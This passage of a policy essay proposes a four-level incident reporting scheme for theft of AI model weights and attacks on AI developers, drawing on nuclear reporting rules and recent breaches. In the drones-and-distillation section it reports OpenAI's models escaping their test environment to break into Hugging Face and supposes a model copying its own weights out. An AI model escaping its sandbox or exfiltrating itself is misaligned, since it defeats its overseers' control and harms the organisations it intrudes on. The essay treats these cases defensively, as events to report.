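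Each deadline starts when a qualified person notices the event. If new facts meet the trigger for a higher level, the shorter deadline starts when staff learn of them. On the first call, staff need only give the company's name, the level, the type of attack and whether it is ongoing. A written report can follow within 60 days. The log can use the same fields as a nuclear security log, plus fields for the accounts involved and the amount of data that left.

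Blocked scans and ordinary failed logins fall below Level 1, and staff log them as daily totals. But three suspicious log entries involving the same account or system within 30 days count as a Level 1 event. This rule is meant to catch an intruder who tests one defence after another. Staff at a nuclear plant might mistake such tests for a run of ordinary faults.

The seven days, ten minutes and three entries are guesses, because developers have published too little about attacks on them for anyone to calculate good thresholds. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy in general, in which early rules can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence can leave society exposed. Developers could sensibly start with rough numbers and revise them after a year. The revision needs a fixed date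 because, as the grid's experience shows, a threshold can otherwise take a long time to arrive.

It is easy to confuse these levels with the five security levels for model weights that RAND, a US research organisation, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. RAND's levels grade a developer's defences by the strongest attacker they could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers who take easy opportunities
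- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking agencies
- SL5: those agencies' top-priority operations

The two scales can be used together. If an amateur reaches the weight systems of a developer that claims to meet SL3, the event is Level 3 and the claim was probably wrong. The most capable attackers on RAND's scale may not set off any of the triggers, so an absence of logged events is weak evidence of safety at a company that foreign governments want to steal from.

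### Insiders and sabotaged training runs

Suppose an engineer has permission to test a model. At 22:00 the engineer's account reads the complete set of weights, although no test is scheduled. The password is valid, so an alarm for stolen logins might not sound. An analyst notices the mismatch at 22:05, which makes it a Level 3 event, and the call is due by 23:05. If the developer learns the next morning that the engineer had started that day's test early, it retracts the report.

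This rule requires researchers to register their work before they open the weights, which would slow them down. It will also produce many false alarms if they keep untidy records. A developer could limit both problems by applying the rule only when someone reads most of a model's weights, but a patient insider could then copy them in small pieces.

The trigger for sabotage is an unapproved change. Poor training results would be a bad trigger, because faulty chips, bad data and coding errors also cause them. The trigger misses malicious changes that a colleague approves without understanding them. These would look normal in the log, so the developer would have to rely on careful code review to catch them.

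Attackers have already tampered with AI systems through the software that runs clusters. Techzine's *Grootschalige aanval op Ray-framework legt AI-securityrisico's bloot* describes a campaign, made public in March 2024, against companies that used Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines. For seven months attackers manipulated models, stole computing time and compromised data. The security firm Oligo blamed a vulnerability in Ray. Anyscale, which develops Ray, replied that the software worked as intended and that users should never have exposed it to the public internet. Many security scans missed the problem because of this dispute. Under the scheme, outsiders in the cluster are a Level 2 event and an altered model is at least Level 3, whether or not the software had a bug.

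### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 100 megabits per second, it takes about 22 hours. The table shows how much of the model a thief could copy if staff noticed the copying as it began but did nothing except prepare their report.

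| Deadline | Copied at 100 Mbit/s | Copied at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1% | 11% |
| 1 hour | 5% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 18% | Everything |
| 24 hours | Everything | Everything, 10 times over |
| 5 days (EU Code) | Everything, 5 times over | Everything, 54 times over |
| 15 days (California) | Everything, 16 times over | Everything, 162 times over |

A thief needs only one of those 54 copies, and could have had the model running elsewhere for almost five days before a report was due. California's deadline would not apply unless the theft had led to an injury or death.

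To stop the copying, staff or an automatic control must cut the connection, and should do so before anyone makes the telephone call. If copying starts at 01:00 on a Saturday at one gigabit per second and an alarm sounds at 01:30, the thief already has 22 percent of the weights. Staff cut the connection at 01:40, when the thief has 30 percent, and the call is due by 01:45. The call is meant to warn other developers, who may rent machines from the same cloud provider or use the software that let the thief in. Under the EU Code, the first report could arrive as late as Thursday.

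With a longer deadline, such as five days, investigators can say more about what happened, and a regulator that wants to check a company's security may prefer an accurate report to a quick one. The nuclear rules provide for both, with a short call first and a written report later.

The example depends heavily on the speed of the connection. At ten gigabits per second, copying the whole model takes 13 minutes, which is less than even the shortest deadline. Storing each parameter in half a byte, a common way to shrink a model, halves all the times. A developer can slow a thief by capping the speed at which data leaves the weight systems. With a cap of ten megabits per second, the copy takes more than nine days. But a thief may copy slowly anyway to avoid notice. At one megabit per second, the theft takes about three months, so a company that deletes its traffic records after 30 days would lose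 most of the evidence.

### What is publicly known about stolen weights

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a complete, private frontier model from a leading developer. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, since the state laws seldom require developers to report a theft.

In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. Companies that host models for others have also been vulnerable. According to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers*, researchers from the security firm Wiz uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, then broke through the barriers between customers and reached private models and data at all three. Wiz told the companies, which fixed the flaws. Under the scheme, each intrusion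 would have been at least Level 3 until the company learned who was behind it.

The clearest recent case involving criminals is at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it found that someone was using its internal credentials. The intruder had reached settings for customers' evaluation jobs, which included passwords and access keys that customers had stored. Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models. It revised this on 9 November, and TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the revision as saying that, for a few accounts, there was also an impact on "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models".

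Based on the facts known on 6 October, this was a Level 2 event with a four-hour deadline. If any of the exposed keys gave access to stored weights, it was Level 3. The later finding about models makes it at least Level 3, and Level 4 unless access records rule out copying. The change took 34 days, which is a good reason to let companies raise an event's level without treating the first report as a failure.

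It is still unclear what the intruder obtained. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* describes the "model weights" of certain customers as compromised but does not mention that they were incomplete. An "incomplete" model could be a checkpoint from an unfinished training run, which a thief may be able to use, or part of a file, which is usually worth much less. Fireworks mainly serves open models, whose weights anyone can download, so the private part may be a customer's adaptation of one. A scheme limited to frontier models might not cover such an adaptation.

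Fireworks linked the October activity to a criminal group that resells stolen access to AI models, a practice known as LLMjacking, so the attackers probably did not set out to steal weights. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that such attacks have left some victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. A developer that classified attacks by motive might have filed this breach under billing fraud and sent it to the wrong people.

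The case also supports calling the owners of exposed keys early. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the attacker used compromised credentials to read Uber drivers' licence data on 7 October, the day after Fireworks found the problem. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber then cut the connection. A call within four hours might have let Uber cut it before the attacker read the data, but only if Fireworks already knew that the credentials gave access to Uber's storage.

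On 23 October, attackers breached a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, they used that access to reach the machines and run an unauthorised job. TechRadar reports that Fireworks noticed and stopped the activity the same day. An unnamed source cited in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

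This was a Level 2 event for Fireworks, and the level would be higher if the machines held private weights. The cloud company would have had its own duty to call, because the intruder in its systems could reach customers' clusters. If it had discovered the breach on 23 October and called Fireworks within four hours, Fireworks might have been able to disconnect the machines before the attackers reached them.

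### Drones, distillation and a model as the attacker

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 would have been Level 4 from the first impact if the buildings housed a compute cluster. Staff could have classified the attack within 15 minutes because they only needed to report that an object had hit the building and started a fire, not who had sent it or why. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted US military work, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* from Tom's Hardware.

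A level based on the final damage would have been assigned much too late. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second zone in Bahrain failed in April and took the whole region offline. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon acknowledged that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. Public accounts of the outages mention banks, payment firms and delivery services rather than AI training, so the strikes are better evidence about the vulnerability of data centres than about attacks on AI developers.

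A strike on a cluster can also lead to the theft of model weights. Drives that survive in a wrecked building may still hold weights, and firefighters, salvage crews and looters may be able to reach those drives. The Level 4 entry should therefore stay open until staff have found or destroyed every drive.

Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, does not fit the scheme. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. If they did, they obtained the outputs by querying the models, as any customer can, and no weights left the developers. The result can still resemble theft, because a rival gains some of the model's abilities. Distillation is also a common technique and not illegal in itself, although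 American developers' terms restrict it.

Counting distillation as Level 4 would group ordinary use with break-ins and require developers to judge why customers were asking questions. A separate category for large-scale misuse of accounts would work better, with periodic reports instead of urgent calls. The normal triggers would still apply if someone used stolen credentials to get the model's outputs or broke into a server to read them.

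The scheme also covers attacks by models, because its triggers do not depend on who or what is responsible. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the intruder reached internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). For Hugging Face, that was Level 2, or Level 3 if a credential opened a store of private weights. For OpenAI, it was Level 2 as soon as staff knew the models had got past the limits on their test environment. OpenAI said its security team had discovered the unusual activity. If both companies had called the same desk, someone there could have matched the reports well before the public learned of the connection.

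If a model copied its own weights to an outside machine, the incident would be Level 4, like any other theft. Staff would still need to record that a model was responsible, because they might have to shut it down everywhere, including on the systems they were using to investigate.

### Where the nuclear approach stops working

Nuclear sites count and measure their material, so a theft should eventually show up as a shortage, but a developer whose model has been copied still has every file. The Level 4 trigger therefore relies on access and traffic records, which a skilled intruder may be able to delete. Storing those records on a separate system that nobody can edit would help, but it would not reveal a theft that the monitoring did not record.

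It is also hard to say when a theft of model weights is over, because a thief can return one copy and keep another, and nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. In a nuclear incident, plant staff can show that a reactor is stable, and police can recover stolen nuclear material. Some Level 4 entries for model theft might stay open for as long as the model remained dangerous, so a developer would need to review them periodically.

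A deadline that starts at discovery would not have exposed the attackers who exploited Ray any earlier. To find intruders sooner, a regulator could require tests in which an authorised team tries to move a dummy file the size of a model out of the systems that store the weights. The developer would record how long staff took to notice. The tests would resemble the NRC's mock attacks on nuclear plants, but would only show how well staff detect the methods the team thought to try.

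Responsibility is simpler at a nuclear plant, where one licensee makes the report, than it was in the October breach. In the breach, a cloud company ran the machines, Fireworks used them and held its customers' data, and those customers had users of their own. The workspace company Notion learned the facts in stages, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. After the first warning on 2 November, the leak appeared to involve only synthetic test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked, and the list of compromised data was final on 8 November.

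No single company in such a chain can see the whole event. Each would have to report its own findings, and the owner of the weights would set the overall level. Contracts could require a cloud provider to pass on a warning within an hour. Getting reports is harder when the provider is in another country, where the developer's government may have no power to demand them.

The most practical gap is that no AI regulator has an equivalent of the NRC's operations centre, which takes calls day and night and can warn other plants. A state emergency office may answer at 01:45 on a Saturday, but its staff are unlikely to know whether the stolen key also opens another developer's cluster. The reporting process that the White House ordered in October could lead to a centre like the NRC's. Until one exists, reports made under a 15-minute deadline would mostly be recorded rather than acted on, and the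 scheme would depend on developers' willingness to warn each other directly.

Developers may be unwilling to report a theft in progress, because they would reveal to competitors that their defences have failed, and the details might help one of those competitors. A neutral intermediary could share the method of attack without naming the victim, but there are so few leading developers that the others might guess which one it was.

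### The critics of nuclear comparisons

Many researchers doubt that nuclear history is a good guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history, along with the objections to doing so. Critics argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also argue that AI is digital and hard to detect, that experts disagree about its risks, and that private actors play a large part in its development, which is fast and hard to predict.

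Some of these objections matter less here, because the scheme draws on the reporting rules of civilian power plants rather than weapons treaties. Private companies run most US plants too. And a developer can detect an unapproved transfer of weights the same way whether customers use the model for poetry or chemistry.

Other objections apply fully. Because model weights are digital, the scheme has no equivalent of a missing fuel rod. The NRC kept its one-hour rule for decades, but a list of systems that hold weights could be out of date within months if developers changed how they trained or served their models. Disagreement about the risks also affects how much cost a rule can justify. Few people dispute that damage to a reactor core would be dangerous, but people may well disagree about whether the theft of a particular model would be. Basing the levels on access lets staff classify an event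 without settling that question, but lawmakers would still face it when deciding which models to cover.

Hatz argues that comparing two very different fields can still be useful, because if a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI, finding out why is itself a lesson. This is a good reason to use nuclear rules to look for gaps, such as the lack of an inventory or an operations centre, but a weaker reason to copy a 15-minute deadline. Justifying the deadline requires evidence that fast warnings help AI companies, and the three days before Uber heard from Fireworks are only one example.

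Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a closer nuclear precedent for weight theft than an armed attack on a power plant. The spies copied information, so nothing went missing. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945 and did not confess until 1950. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose account of the spying is covered in Hatz's review, concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even from a project with the security of Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory. If he is right, a reporting scheme can limit the harm from some thefts but should not be the main protection.

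### Ortega's alternative: reporting broken claims

Ortega proposes a different way to define an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. For example, the developer might claim that the model cannot help a person without cyber expertise attack the power grid, and support this with test results. Any later event that weakened one of these claims would be an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest.

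The OECD defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead" to certain harms. Ortega points out that staff on duty may lack the expertise to judge this, for instance when someone is about to use a model in an attack on a water treatment plant. If experts do the difficult analysis in advance and write it up as a case, staff can check the event against a list of claims.

Ortega's proposal covers models in public use, but a developer could write a similar case for the security of its weights. The developer might claim that no single employee can copy them, or that an alarm will sound if someone misuses a supplier's key. An event like the one at Uber would disprove the second claim, because the attacker there used valid credentials and, according to David, Uber's alerts never fired. Such an event would be reportable even before anyone knew what the attacker had taken.

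This approach can catch events that nobody thought to put in a table of triggers. For example, if researchers found a way to reconstruct weights from a chip's power consumption, several security claims would be in doubt even though no one had entered any zone. A failed alarm test would also count, even with no attacker involved.

Ortega acknowledges that developers could file fewer reports by making few claims. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims bring back some of the uncertainty the method was meant to remove, because night-shift staff would again have to judge whether a strange login weakened one. Ortega also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim.

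The proposal's timing suits misuse of a released model better than theft. Weights are already worth stealing before release, when Ortega's national security case might not exist yet. A 24-hour deadline is also long compared with the 2.2 hours it takes to copy the example model over a fast connection.

However, under his proposal, the agency could follow up on the first report by examining the model and the developer's documents to find the root cause, and then require all relevant developers to improve their security. In the four-level scheme, other developers receive a warning but do not have to act on it.

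Developers could combine the two methods, using observable triggers to start the clock and a written case to review the event afterwards. After any event at Level 2 or above, staff would check which claims it had weakened and whether the triggers had detected it early enough. A developer in Uber's position might then add a Level 2 trigger for any use of a supplier's key from outside that supplier's network.
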